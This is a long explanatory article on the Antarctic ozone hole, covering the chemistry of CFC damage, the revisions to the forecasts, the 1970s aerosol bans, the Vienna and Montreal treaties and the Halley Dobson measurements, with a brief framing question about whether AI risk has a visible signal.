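# Antarctic Ozone Hole Images, the Montreal Protocol and the Search for a Visible Signal of AI Risk

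## The ozone layer, CFCs and the treaties in outline

The Antarctic ozone hole is a severe thinning of the ozone in the upper atmosphere over Antarctica each southern spring. Its main cause is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that had been in use for more than forty years when chemists first warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone. British scientists reported the Antarctic loss in 1985, and soon afterwards NASA showed satellite maps of a depleted area as large as the continent. In September 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. United Nations Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called it perhaps the most successful international agreement yet made.

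The hole still forms every year. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) ranked the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States. Its scientists attribute the size to unusual weather and still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

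### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. The standard lay account is a set of twenty questions and answers, published by NOAA, that scientists from many countries wrote for the 2022 international assessment of ozone depletion. One of these, NOAA's *What is ozone, how is it formed*, states that about 90% of ozone is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 km above the ground and extends to about 50 km. The ozone layer is the part with the highest concentration, between roughly 15 and 35 km up. Even there, ozone makes up only a few thousand of every billion molecules of air.

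Sunlight makes ozone in two steps. Ultraviolet radiation splits an ordinary oxygen molecule into two single atoms, and each atom then joins another oxygen molecule, so that three molecules of oxygen become two of ozone. Other reactions destroy ozone continually, some of them with natural compounds of hydrogen and nitrogen. The amount overhead depends on the balance between the two processes, and a chemical that speeds up the destruction will lower it even while production goes on as before. (Ozone also forms near the ground, where it is a pollutant that harms lungs and crops. That is a separate problem.)

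The ozone layer matters because it absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which scientists divide into bands by wavelength, measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Shorter wavelengths carry more energy. NOAA's *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?* explains that the layer absorbs all UV-C (100 to 280 nanometres), the most energetic band, and very little UV-A (315 to 400), the least energetic. It absorbs most UV-B (280 to 315), and a thinner layer lets more of it reach the ground.

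UV-B causes sunburn, and too much of it weakens the immune system and raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. It also damages land plants, including crops, and the single-celled organisms that marine food chains depend on. Measurements in NOAA's *Does depletion of the ozone layer increase ground-level ultraviolet radiation?* show that the UV Index, the scale many countries use to report the strength of burning sunlight to the public, roughly doubles when total ozone falls by half. DNA damage is about twice as sensitive to ozone loss as the index is, because the shorter UV-B wavelengths do the most biological harm.

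The change was much harder to notice where people live. At Palmer Station, on the Antarctic Peninsula, the highest ultraviolet index values are now about two and a half times what they were before the hole, and in spring they exceed those in San Diego. In San Diego, measurements since 1992 are almost indistinguishable from the values scientists have reconstructed for the years before depletion. Before the early 1990s, few instruments suited to tracking long-term trends were recording ultraviolet light at ground level, and skin cancer typically appears long after the exposure that causes it. The medical case for protecting ozone in 1987 therefore rested on projections rather than a count of patients.

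### Total column ozone and the Dobson unit

Scientists usually report ozone as a total for a place: all the ozone in a vertical column of air above it, from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. This is total column ozone, and its unit is the Dobson unit (DU). The formal definition, in IUPAC's *Dobson unit* (IUPAC is the international body that standardises chemical terms), works by an imagined compression. Take all the ozone in the column, bring it down to a temperature of 0 °C and a pressure of 760 Torr, which is ordinary sea-level pressure, and measure the thickness of the layer of pure gas that results. One Dobson unit is a thickness of a hundredth of a millimetre. The conversion is therefore a division by 100:

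- 300 DU ÷ 100 = a layer 3 mm thick
- 150 DU ÷ 100 = a layer 1.5 mm thick

One Dobson unit (DU) corresponds to about 2.7 × 10²⁰ molecules of ozone above each square metre of ground. In the atmosphere, these molecules are spread through tens of kilometres of thin air rather than gathered in a layer of pure ozone.

Total ozone averages about 300 DU globally, and NOAA's *How is total ozone distributed over the globe?* gives 200 to 500 DU as the typical range. Sunlight produces most ozone over the tropics, but slow stratospheric winds carry it towards the poles, where it accumulates. Total ozone is therefore lowest near the equator for most of the year and higher in the middle and high latitudes. It also changes with the season and with passing weather. A reading of 250 DU would be normal over the equator but would mean a substantial loss over Antarctica in October, so each reading has to be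 compared with a baseline of normal values for that place and time of year.

The baseline for the Antarctic spring is about 350 DU, the level of the early 1970s. NOAA's *How severe is the depletion of the Antarctic ozone layer?* reports that the lowest values inside the hole were close to 150 DU in late September 2021. That is a loss of 57%, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone at standard temperature and pressure thinning from 3.5 mm to 1.5 mm. At some places and times the loss reaches two-thirds. Most of the loss occurs in one band of altitude. A balloon that NOAA launched from the South Pole in October 2020 found essentially no ozone between 14 and 20 km, the central part of the ozone layer, but ozone remained above and below. By convention, the edge of the hole is where total ozone falls to 220 DU. No part of the Antarctic fell below that level until the early 1980s.

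### CFCs and their makers

CFCs contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon. The main ones are CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113. Chemists developed the first of them in the 1920s as refrigerants that were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the older ones, which could kill if they leaked. CFCs also had no colour or smell and reacted with almost nothing, which made them useful for much else. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), describes them as the preferred chemical by the mid-1970s for refrigeration, air conditioning, spray-can propellant, cleaning electronic parts and forming the bubbles in plastic foam.

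CFCs reach the ozone layer because they are stable, the same property that made them safe to use in a kitchen. Unlike most pollutants, they don't soon react or wash out in the rain, as NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* explains, so they build up in the lower atmosphere until air currents lift them into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle that frees the chlorine to react again. The lower atmosphere mixes within weeks to months, long before CFCs break down. The gases are therefore about as abundant in the southern stratosphere as in the northern, even though most emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, and CFCs released in Europe added to the chlorine over Antarctica.

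Hundreds of millions of people used CFCs, but few companies made them. JBA Risk Management's *How humanity successfully averted an environmental catastrophe* contrasts this with fossil fuels, noting that the ozone treaty had to deal with a limited number of chemicals, uses and manufacturers. The largest manufacturer was the American company DuPont. The production process probably explains much of this concentration. Manufacturers made CFCs by treating chlorine compounds such as carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which is corrosive and highly toxic. This favoured large chemical firms that already had the plant and experience to handle the chemical.

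### The polar vortex and the Antarctic spring

Chlorine is spread throughout the stratosphere, and the hole forms over Antarctica mostly because of the weather there. During the Antarctic winter, the sun stays below the horizon and the stratosphere cools. Strong winds form a ring around the continent, called the polar vortex, which largely prevents the air inside from mixing with the warmer, ozone-rich air outside, so the trapped air grows even colder. Below about −78 °C, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, which is normally too warm and dry for them. Reactions on the surfaces of the cloud particles convert chlorine from inactive compounds into a form that attacks ozone.

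The Arctic also has a vortex, but it is weaker because mountains and the contrast between land and sea in the north disturb the winds and let warmer air in. According to NOAA's *Why has an “ozone hole” appeared over Antarctica*, the lowest stratospheric temperatures average about −92 °C over Antarctica in July and August, compared with about −80 °C over the Arctic in midwinter. The air stays cold enough for polar stratospheric clouds to form for about five months in the south and for one to four months in a typical northern winter.

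The reactions that destroy ozone need sunlight, which is missing in midwinter. When the sun returns at the end of winter, the chlorine is ready to react and the vortex still holds the air in place. Ozone falls quickly through September, and the depletion peaks in early October. From the middle of that month the stratosphere warms and the clouds stop forming. The vortex usually breaks up in late November or early December, air rich in ozone flows in from lower latitudes, and by mid-December the hole has typically gone. Someone who measured Antarctic ozone only in January or February could easily have missed the hole entirely.

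The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to the state of the chemistry, because it depends on cold and on the vortex as well as on chlorine. In 2019 a burst of warmer air from the middle latitudes produced one of the smallest September holes since the 1980s, though the amount of chlorine overhead had barely changed. The 2026 hole was large because weather systems from below did little to disturb the vortex. Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, told NOAA that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

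### A convention and a protocol

Two treaties deal with ozone. The first, the Vienna Convention of 1985, is a framework convention, which means it sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements. Its members agreed to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment from the effects of damage to the ozone layer, and to cooperate on observations, research and sharing information. It did not require any country to make less of any chemical, and IISD records that many people found this disappointing.

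A protocol is a further treaty under such a convention and can add the obligations that the convention lacks. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set controls on the production and consumption of CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals that contain bromine and were used in fire extinguishers. It also included procedures for members to tighten the controls or add chemicals as the science changed.

Working in two stages lets governments that disagree about limits agree to study a problem together and keep meeting. The framework may remain empty if no protocol follows, but in the ozone case one followed after two years.

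### Chronology, 1974 to 1992

Most of these dates come from the timeline that NOAA publishes with its questions and answers; the entry for 1981 comes from IISD.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. |
| 1977 | The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopts a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. |
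| 1978 | The continuous satellite record of global ozone begins. |
| 1981 | Work towards a global framework convention begins with a formal decision to draft one. |
| 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. |
| 1985 | Three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey report the Antarctic ozone loss in the journal *Nature*. |
| 1987 | On 16 September, governments agree the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. |
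| 1988 | The International Ozone Trends Panel issues its report. |
| 1990 | The London Amendment extends the Protocol to further chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride. |
| 1992 | The Copenhagen Amendment adds methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes for CFCs. |

The satellite maps reached the public between the scientific report of 1985 and the treaty of 1987. That order does not show whether the maps changed the treaty, hastened it, or merely accompanied an agreement that was already on its way. IISD comes close to presenting the three as cause and effect when it moves directly from public awareness of the hole to coordinated action by the world's leaders. Whether the maps mattered bears on a newer risk, that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a large scale. Does that risk have a visible signal, like the ozone maps, that shows non-specialists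 the danger is real or growing?

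## What theory predicted and what governments did, 1974–1985

For eleven years the case against CFCs rested on calculation. Nobody had measured an ozone loss they could confidently blame on the chemicals, and no map of one existed. The period therefore shows what a scientific warning can achieve before there is visible evidence for it. This warning led to a sharp reduction in the use of CFCs in spray cans, mainly in North America and Scandinavia, but had little effect on most other uses.

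### The argument of 1974

By 1974 chemists knew that a trace gas could control ozone. Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston had shown in 1970 and 1971 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in the natural stratosphere, and that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft might add to the effect. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to a 1982 US National Research Council (NRC) report, Cicerone explains why small amounts are enough. Nitrogen oxides are catalysts, so they drive the reaction without being used up. If each catalyst molecule goes through the reaction cycle 10,000 times, a gas at one part per billion can control another at ten parts per million.

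Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what happens to CFCs after people release them. Measurements had found CFC-11 and CFC-12 throughout the lower atmosphere in amounts roughly equal to everything industry had ever produced, so hardly anything seemed to be removing them. Molina and Rowland ruled out the usual ways air loses a pollutant. The two gases barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out and the oceans take up little. Sunlight near the ground cannot break them down because they are transparent to wavelengths longer than 290 nanometres. They do not react with the hydroxyl radical (OH), a fragment of the water molecule that removes methane and many other gases from the air. Rapid uptake by living things also seemed unlikely.

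The remaining possibility was that CFCs drift upwards until they meet shorter-wavelength ultraviolet light. Oxygen absorbs the shortest wavelengths and ozone the longer ones, but some light between about 175 and 220 nanometres penetrates into the stratosphere, where CFCs absorb it and lose a chlorine atom. Molina and Rowland calculated that most of this would happen between 25 and 35 km up, where ozone is plentiful, and that the gases would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere.

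The freed chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps, which notes from Columbia University set out together with their net effect:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂
- Net effect: O + O₃ → 2 O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming an oxygen molecule and releasing the chlorine. That free oxygen atom can come from another ozone molecule split by sunlight. Cicerone counts that molecule too, so in his account each cycle converts two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. According to the Columbia notes, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

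The cycle is interrupted when a chlorine atom reacts with methane instead of ozone and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl can later break up the hydrogen chloride and release the chlorine. The amount of active chlorine therefore depends heavily on the amount of hydroxyl, which chemists knew only roughly in 1974.

Molina and Rowland then calculated that if industry went on releasing the two gases at the rate of the early 1970s, their concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times the existing level before losses caught up with emissions. In the long run, even the 1972 rate of production would supply chlorine atoms to the stratosphere about as fast as natural sources supply nitric oxide, which already helped to regulate ozone there. They also reached a conclusion that bears on later arguments for delay. Because CFCs take years to reach the altitude at which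 they break up, the damage would go on increasing for a while after anyone first observed it, and recovery could take as long as the gases last.

Their calculation covered only reactions between gases. They noted that almost nothing was known about chlorine reactions on solid particles, which later turned out to matter over Antarctica.

### How the forecasts moved

The 1974 article gave no percentage for the ozone loss that CFCs would eventually cause. Estimates came later, and accounts disagree about the first one. *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) puts the original warning at 20% to 30%, while *The Hole Story* (Reason, 1992), a sceptical magazine article, gives 7% to 13% over a century. Different assumptions about how fast production would grow probably explain much of the gap. Michael McElroy of Harvard University predicted a 10% loss within 15 years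 if use continued at the same rate, according to *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

Official assessments did not settle the matter. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the NRC had more than doubled its estimate in three years. The table compares the main figures. The reasons for the first three revisions come from Cicerone's history of the calculations.

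| Forecast | Eventual loss of total column ozone | Reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| First warnings, mid-1970s | 20–30% (Los Angeles Times) or 7–13% (Reason) | Starting point |
| NRC, 1976 | 7.5% (Jacobs) | Modellers added chlorine nitrate, a compound that holds chlorine in an inactive form |
| NRC, 1979 | 16.5% (Jacobs) | A new rate for the reaction of nitric oxide with HO₂, which produces hydroxyl |
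| Calculations with 1981 reaction rates | About 6% (Cicerone) | New rates for several reactions, most of which remove hydroxyl faster |
| Widely accepted estimate, 1984 | 2–4% (Los Angeles Times) | Further refinement of the calculations |

Most of the changes in the forecasts came from new laboratory measurements of reaction rates, often because a revised rate altered the calculated amount of hydroxyl. More hydroxyl meant more active chlorine and a larger ozone loss. The revisions after 1979 lowered all three and brought the models closer to the amounts of chlorine monoxide that balloon instruments had measured below 30 km. But when Cicerone wrote, several compounds on which the forecasts depended, including chlorine nitrate, had still not been detected in the atmosphere, and he expected the best estimate to keep rising and falling.

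The international ozone assessment of 1985 gives another reason why the later figures were so low. Other gases were increasing along with CFCs. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane and nitrous oxide interfere with the chemistry in other ways. When modellers increased several of these gases together, total ozone rose by the end of the calculation for some combinations, even with continued use of CFCs.

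The qualitative case for the Molina–Rowland hypothesis had grown stronger. Cicerone judged that field measurements had supported every element of it and that it had survived more than seven years of re-examination. But nobody could determine the size of the effect. A single headline percentage did not separate the evidence that the effect was real from the uncertainty about its size, so a reader of the 1984 figures could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

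### Why nobody expected to see the loss soon

Modellers expected chlorine to do its first clear damage about 40 km above the ground. The second step of the cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are much more common high in the stratosphere, where the ultraviolet light is strong and the air is thin. Lower down, a free oxygen atom soon joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone, and more of the chlorine sits in compounds such as hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The revisions of 1979 to 1981 barely changed the predictions for the upper stratosphere. Cicerone wrote that there was no longer any serious doubt about a strong disturbance there.

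Most ozone, however, lies below 35 km, so even a large proportional loss at 40 km reduces the total column only slightly. The loss is also partly offset, because a thinner upper layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the air below, where it makes new ozone. Cicerone thought extra production below about 25 km, helped by rising carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, might leave the total almost unchanged, though the ozone would be at different heights and latitudes.

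The 1979 NRC panel expected half of the eventual ozone loss to occur within the first thirty years. If the same proportion held for the later estimate of 6%, ozone would fall by 3% in thirty years, or about 1% a decade. On a global average of 300 DU, that is about 3 DU a decade, far less than the ordinary variation with place and season.

Other changes could easily hide such a small trend. Cicerone cites an estimate that growing air traffic had added enough ozone near the ground and at flight altitude in the Northern Hemisphere to raise the total overhead by 1.5% between 1970 and 1980. That would more than cancel the loss predicted for the decade. Donald Heath made an early claim to have detected the damage. Using a satellite instrument, he reported that ozone at 40 km, an altitude that fitted the theory, had fallen by nearly 9% between 1971 and 1977. But researchers doubted whether the instrument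 had stayed stable enough over seven years to measure long-term change in total ozone, and the result did not settle the argument.

The standard models also could not predict a loss specific to Antarctica, because they treated the atmosphere as one vertical column, averaged over the globe, with a rough allowance for the mixing of air. Newer models added latitude, and by 1985 some of them predicted losses that varied strongly from the equator to the poles, but their global averages were close to the old ones. Scientists who wanted to detect ozone depletion were therefore looking for a slow worldwide decline or a change at 40 km, not a sudden loss lower down, over one continent and in one season.

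### What the warning achieved

Within months, Molina and Rowland held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC spray cans for cosmetics and household convenience. They warned that even a 10% depletion of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). In November 1974 the NRDC petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, for an immediate ban.

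Spray cans were a good target because, unlike the ozone layer, they were visible, and people could choose another product at the shop. In February 1975 the television comedy *All in the Family* worked the danger to the ozone layer into an episode. That June Oregon became the first state to ban CFC aerosols, with effect from 1977, and the maker of Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American manufacturer of aerosol sprays, announced it would give up CFCs. Other manufacturers followed in July, and by August some were advertising against their competitors' CFCs, according to the timeline by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*. New York required a warning label.

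Federal regulators moved more slowly. According to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, the CPSC rejected the NRDC's petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence that CFCs harmed ozone. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration nevertheless proposed a phase-out the next month, and the CPSC granted the petition, citing the risk of injury from the destruction of stratospheric ozone. No one had observed that destruction, so the CPSC classified the products as hazardous on the basis of a forecast the Academy had endorsed.

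Three agencies jointly issued the ban in March 1978. It exempted essential uses, including some medicines and insecticides. Manufacturers had to stop making the banned products by 15 December 1978 and stop shipping them between states by 15 April 1979, according to *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, a 1978 report in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Much of the fall in CFC use came before any of these dates. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1978 press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* gives the amount released from aerosols as 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977 (roughly 232,000 and 136,000 tonnes), a drop of about 40%. Consumers and competition caused part of the drop, but so did the prospect of a ban, which any manufacturer could foresee by 1976 at the latest. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues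 overstate the case when they say that almost every American company switched before the government acted. In 1977 the CPSC and its partner agencies still expected their proposal to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold each year.

The Federal Register (1993), the US government's official journal, reports that aerosols made up more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s. It credits the ban with cutting this use by about 95%, which removed nearly half of the national total. These figures are consistent only if the cut is measured from the mid-1970s, so the reduction credited to the ban also includes the voluntary decline.

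Other countries went in the same direction, though not many of them:

| Country | Measure on CFC aerosols |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Ban announced in December 1977, effective in 1979 |
| Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Taiwan | Bans from 1978 or later |
| West Germany, Switzerland | Industry associations agreed to a 30% cut from the 1976 level by 1979 |
| Mexico | Producers switched voluntarily, with government support |

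The Mexican case had more to do with price than with ozone. Hydrocarbon propellants cost much less than CFCs, and Mexican producers had to compete with cheaper American cans. Low cost also helps explain why American companies could switch so quickly.

Andersen and Rockström's group show that worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals grew steadily until 1975 and then stayed about level until 1984. They credit the boycott with ending the growth. The timing supports this, though two recessions in the same decade may also have helped. While total emissions were level, the uses of CFCs were changing. Aerosol sales fell, but producers promoted new uses, such as CFC-113 as a solvent in the aerospace and electronics industries, and from 1985 total emissions climbed fast again.

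### Where it stalled, and the industry's case

After the aerosol ban, American regulators meant to go on to other uses of CFCs. They had held a public meeting in October 1977 on refrigeration and similar applications, according to the text of an aerosol rule in the Reagan Library (2024). A year later the EPA was still considering whether to restrict those uses. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) has no entry between the ban of March 1978 and the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Anne Gorsuch, the first head of the EPA under President Reagan, dismissed ozone depletion as one more environmental scare, according to Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* (2021). Most of Western Europe was still using CFC spray cans.

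In the 1970s, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible scientific evidence showed that they threatened health. Until then, it would keep making them. The promise put the burden of proof on the critics and did not define what would count as proof.

The industry had some respectable arguments for this position. Nobody had observed a loss of ozone, and the theory depended on a chain of reaction rates that chemists kept correcting. The predicted loss went from 7.5% to 16.5% and then down to 6% within about five years, which made it hard to justify closing factories on the strength of the forecast. Others shared the manufacturers' doubts. Jacobs reported that a British government study found too little was known for such estimates to mean much, and the Academy itself had recommended delay in 1976. At the modelled rate of about 1% a decade, the ozone layer would shrink by about 0.2% during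 two more years of research.

CFCs were also harder to replace outside spray cans. Deodorant can be sprayed with a hydrocarbon propellant or a pump, but makers of refrigerators and air conditioners said they had no safe alternative. That was at least a serious engineering objection in the 1970s.

In 1972, two years before the warning, DuPont invited the world's CFC producers to a meeting on what happened to the gases in the environment. Nineteen companies then formed a research panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on work at universities and government laboratories. Andersen and Sherman's group, who otherwise criticize the industry, consider this money an important supplement to public research.

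Other parts of the campaign are harder to defend. DuPont's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale". CFC makers ran full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the findings, and a trade publication, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that Rowland and Molina were KGB agents. Companies tried to discourage public funding for research that might go against them. European aerosol firms denied that alternatives existed, although the European products sold in the United States already contained no CFCs.

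In 1974, Molina and Rowland had identified the weakness in the case for waiting. Delay does little harm only if the damage stops soon after the emissions do, but CFCs can last up to 150 years. If proof meant a measured decline in global ozone, the models implied that it would take decades, because a fall of 3 DU per decade would be hard to distinguish from natural variation. DuPont's condition was therefore much harder to meet than it sounded, unless ozone changed in a way the models had not predicted.

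### Vienna, March 1985

International research work had meanwhile begun with a meeting of experts in Washington in March 1977. UNEP's *Ozone Layer Proceedings of Meeting of Experts* (1979) lists the meeting's tasks as reviewing what scientists knew about the ozone layer, dividing up the research, and collecting industrial and commercial information. A coordinating committee followed. When it met in Paris in November 1979, well before there was any treaty text to discuss, the participants named by UNEP included eleven governments and an industry group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association.

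Drafting of the Vienna Convention began after the formal decision of 1981 and ended in March 1985. Andersen and Sherman's group count 34 countries that agreed to it, while Works in Progress gives 20 that signed up. The framework convention was cautious even in its wording, mentioning CFCs only in an annex, among many substances thought capable of changing the ozone layer.

Besides the convention, governments that wanted controls secured a resolution at Vienna asking UNEP to convene negotiations on a CFC protocol, with 1987 as the target for its adoption. No government had yet accepted a figure for cuts.

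The British Antarctic Survey's scientists published their measurements of the ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. Popular accounts sometimes reverse this order. Works in Progress, for example, presents the discovery as one of the causes of the Vienna Convention. When the delegates at Vienna agreed to negotiate limits on CFCs, the widely accepted forecast was an ozone loss of 2% to 4%, lower than at any point since the first warning.

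## How the ozone loss was measured from the ground and from space

When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, two groups of scientists already had evidence that the accepted forecast was badly wrong for Antarctica. Around Christmas 1984, the British Antarctic Survey had sent *Nature* a paper on its ground measurements. NASA scientists had submitted a conference abstract that December on low Antarctic ozone in their satellite data. The British record came mainly from one station and went back to the 1950s. NASA's record covered the whole region but was continuous only from late 1978.

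### Two wavelengths of ultraviolet light

The station, Halley, stood on a floating ice shelf at about 76° south and used a Dobson spectrophotometer. Jonathan Shanklin, the physicist who processed the readings, describes how the instrument works in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*. It measures sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that ozone absorbs weakly. More ozone overhead dims the first much more than the second, so their ratio gives the amount of ozone. Anything that dims both equally, such as dirt on a lens, leaves the ratio unchanged.

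For either wavelength, the intensity at the ground (I) depends on the intensity above the atmosphere (I₀), the total column ozone (X), how strongly ozone absorbs that wavelength (α), and the relative length of the light's path through the ozone layer (μ). Leaving aside the light that air and dust scatter, which needs a separate correction:

log I = log I₀ − αμX

Subtracting this equation for the weakly absorbed wavelength (2) from the same equation for the strongly absorbed one (1), and solving for ozone, gives:

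X = [log(I₀₁/I₀₂) − log(I₁/I₂)] ÷ [(α₁ − α₂)μ]

The instrument measures I₁/I₂, the absorption coefficients come from laboratory work, and μ is calculated from the height of the Sun. It equals 1 when the Sun is overhead and grows as the Sun sinks. At Halley, according to the British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data*, μ at noon is about 7.6 on 1 September, 3.2 on 1 October and 2.05 on 1 November. On 1 October, the light passes through 960 DU of ozone if the column is 300 DU and 640 DU if it is 200 DU, a large difference that is easy to measure. Readings from late August, when the Sun barely clears the horizon, are less accurate, and *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985* (Shanklin, 2020) dates the main observing season from 6 September to 6 April.

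Nobody at Halley could directly measure the remaining term, I₀₁/I₀₂, the ratio above the atmosphere. Observers find it by taking readings through a clear day. If ozone holds steady, log(I₁/I₂) plotted against μ makes a straight line, and extending the line to μ = 0 gives log(I₀₁/I₀₂). An error in this constant shifts the calculated ozone by an amount that shrinks as μ grows, so an apparent rise or fall in ozone between morning and noon can reveal a badly calibrated instrument.

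These constants needed correcting before the readings could serve as a baseline. Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, reviewed the measurements made since 1957 at Halley and a more northerly station, Argentine Islands. He found that the instruments' constants were inconsistent and recalculated the data into consistent series. When laboratories later revised the absorption coefficients, the Survey multiplied its figures from 1957 to 1972 by 0.9743, which turns 300 DU into 292. This adjustment would matter a great deal in a search for a loss of 1% a decade, but it is small compared with the loss at Halley.

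### The October decline

NOAA reports that the first Dobson instruments in Antarctica measured about 300 DU in spring in the 1950s. October means at Halley varied from year to year but stayed near that level for most of the next two decades. By 1983, according to the University of Reading, the monthly mean had fallen below 200 DU. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the ozone layer over Halley in 1984 was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, which is again about 200 DU. The loss was roughly 100 DU, whereas models had led scientists to expect a global decline of about 3 DU per decade.

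The start of the decline is harder to date. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, describes a smooth fall from about 1975, confined to the spring. The University at Albany's *Measured Ozone Depletion* puts the first signs at around 1976, visible only with hindsight. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues in the 1988 international assessment, is more cautious. The Halley values for the 1970s look somewhat lower than those for the 1950s and 1960s, but satellite measurements over the station changed little between 1970–72 and 1979. Both kinds of data show a rapid fall after the late 1970s.

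Nobody noticed the fall in ozone as it happened, because most of the readings were still figures on paper. Calculating one ozone value with log tables and a slide rule took about ten minutes, and observers took up to a dozen readings a day. When Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977, years of readings had yet to be processed. He supervised two colleagues who typed them into a computer, and he wrote the programs that calculated the ozone values.

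The Survey was planning an open day at its Cambridge headquarters, and people were worried that Concorde and spray cans might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely. To reassure visitors, he decided to display the latest year's values beside those from a decade earlier, expecting them to match, but found that October ozone had fallen. His superior, Joe Farman, was not convinced by a single year's data. In *Jon Shanklin*, an interview with Norton (1999), Shanklin explained that the date of the spring warming varies, so October values could be high one year and low the next. An earlier analysis by the Survey had recommended looking for trends in the southern autumn, when ozone varies least from day to day. The advice was statistically sound, but it had led the group to look for CFC damage in February and March, when there was none.

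### Ruling out the instrument

A steady decline could also have come from a failing instrument or careless records. Shanklin found some mundane errors. Observers had noted the time on the station's clocks instead of universal time, or entered the wrong code for the type of observation, and typists had confused ones with sevens. He couldn't explain a few readings until thirty years later, when he realised that people had swapped digits, writing 1011 for 1101.

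In December 1981 Shanklin sailed south with a new Dobson, number 123, and ran it beside the old one, number 31, for a fortnight. The Survey had planned the purchase mainly to rotate and overhaul its instruments, but it also wanted to be sure the low readings were real. The hut at Halley had room for only one instrument, so Shanklin operated the new one outside on the snow at about −12 °C, which exposed an error in the manufacturer's temperature correction. Once this was corrected, the two instruments agreed.

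He told Norton that one advantage of the Halley record was its use of the same instrument from 1956 onwards, but the Survey's list shows three instruments, numbers 31, 73 and 123, at the station between 1956 and 1984. The record's consistency therefore depended on comparisons between instruments and on Farman's recalculation, as well as on continuity.

The strongest argument against an instrumental fault was that it would have had to appear every October and disappear by March. The Survey considered several possible causes. Temperature was unlikely, because the hut kept the instrument at a nearly constant temperature and regular tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal change. Observers might have aligned the instrument badly in spring, but experiments showed that this changed the result by only a few Dobson units. The decline also continued even though the staff taking the readings changed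 every two years.

Once he had cleared the backlog, Shanklin plotted the lowest spring ozone value for each year on graph paper. In November 1984 he put a draft on the desks of Farman and his colleague Brian Gardiner. Farman thought *Nature* would want an explanation as well as observations, and spent some weeks working one out.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that spring ozone in Antarctica had fallen considerably while the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently stayed the same. They took this as a reason to look for a chemical cause. They thought the intense cold from midwinter until well into spring made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely vulnerable to rising chlorine, chiefly because chlorine alters the balance between two nitrogen oxides. They also criticised the use of models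 built for 30° north as estimates for the whole globe.

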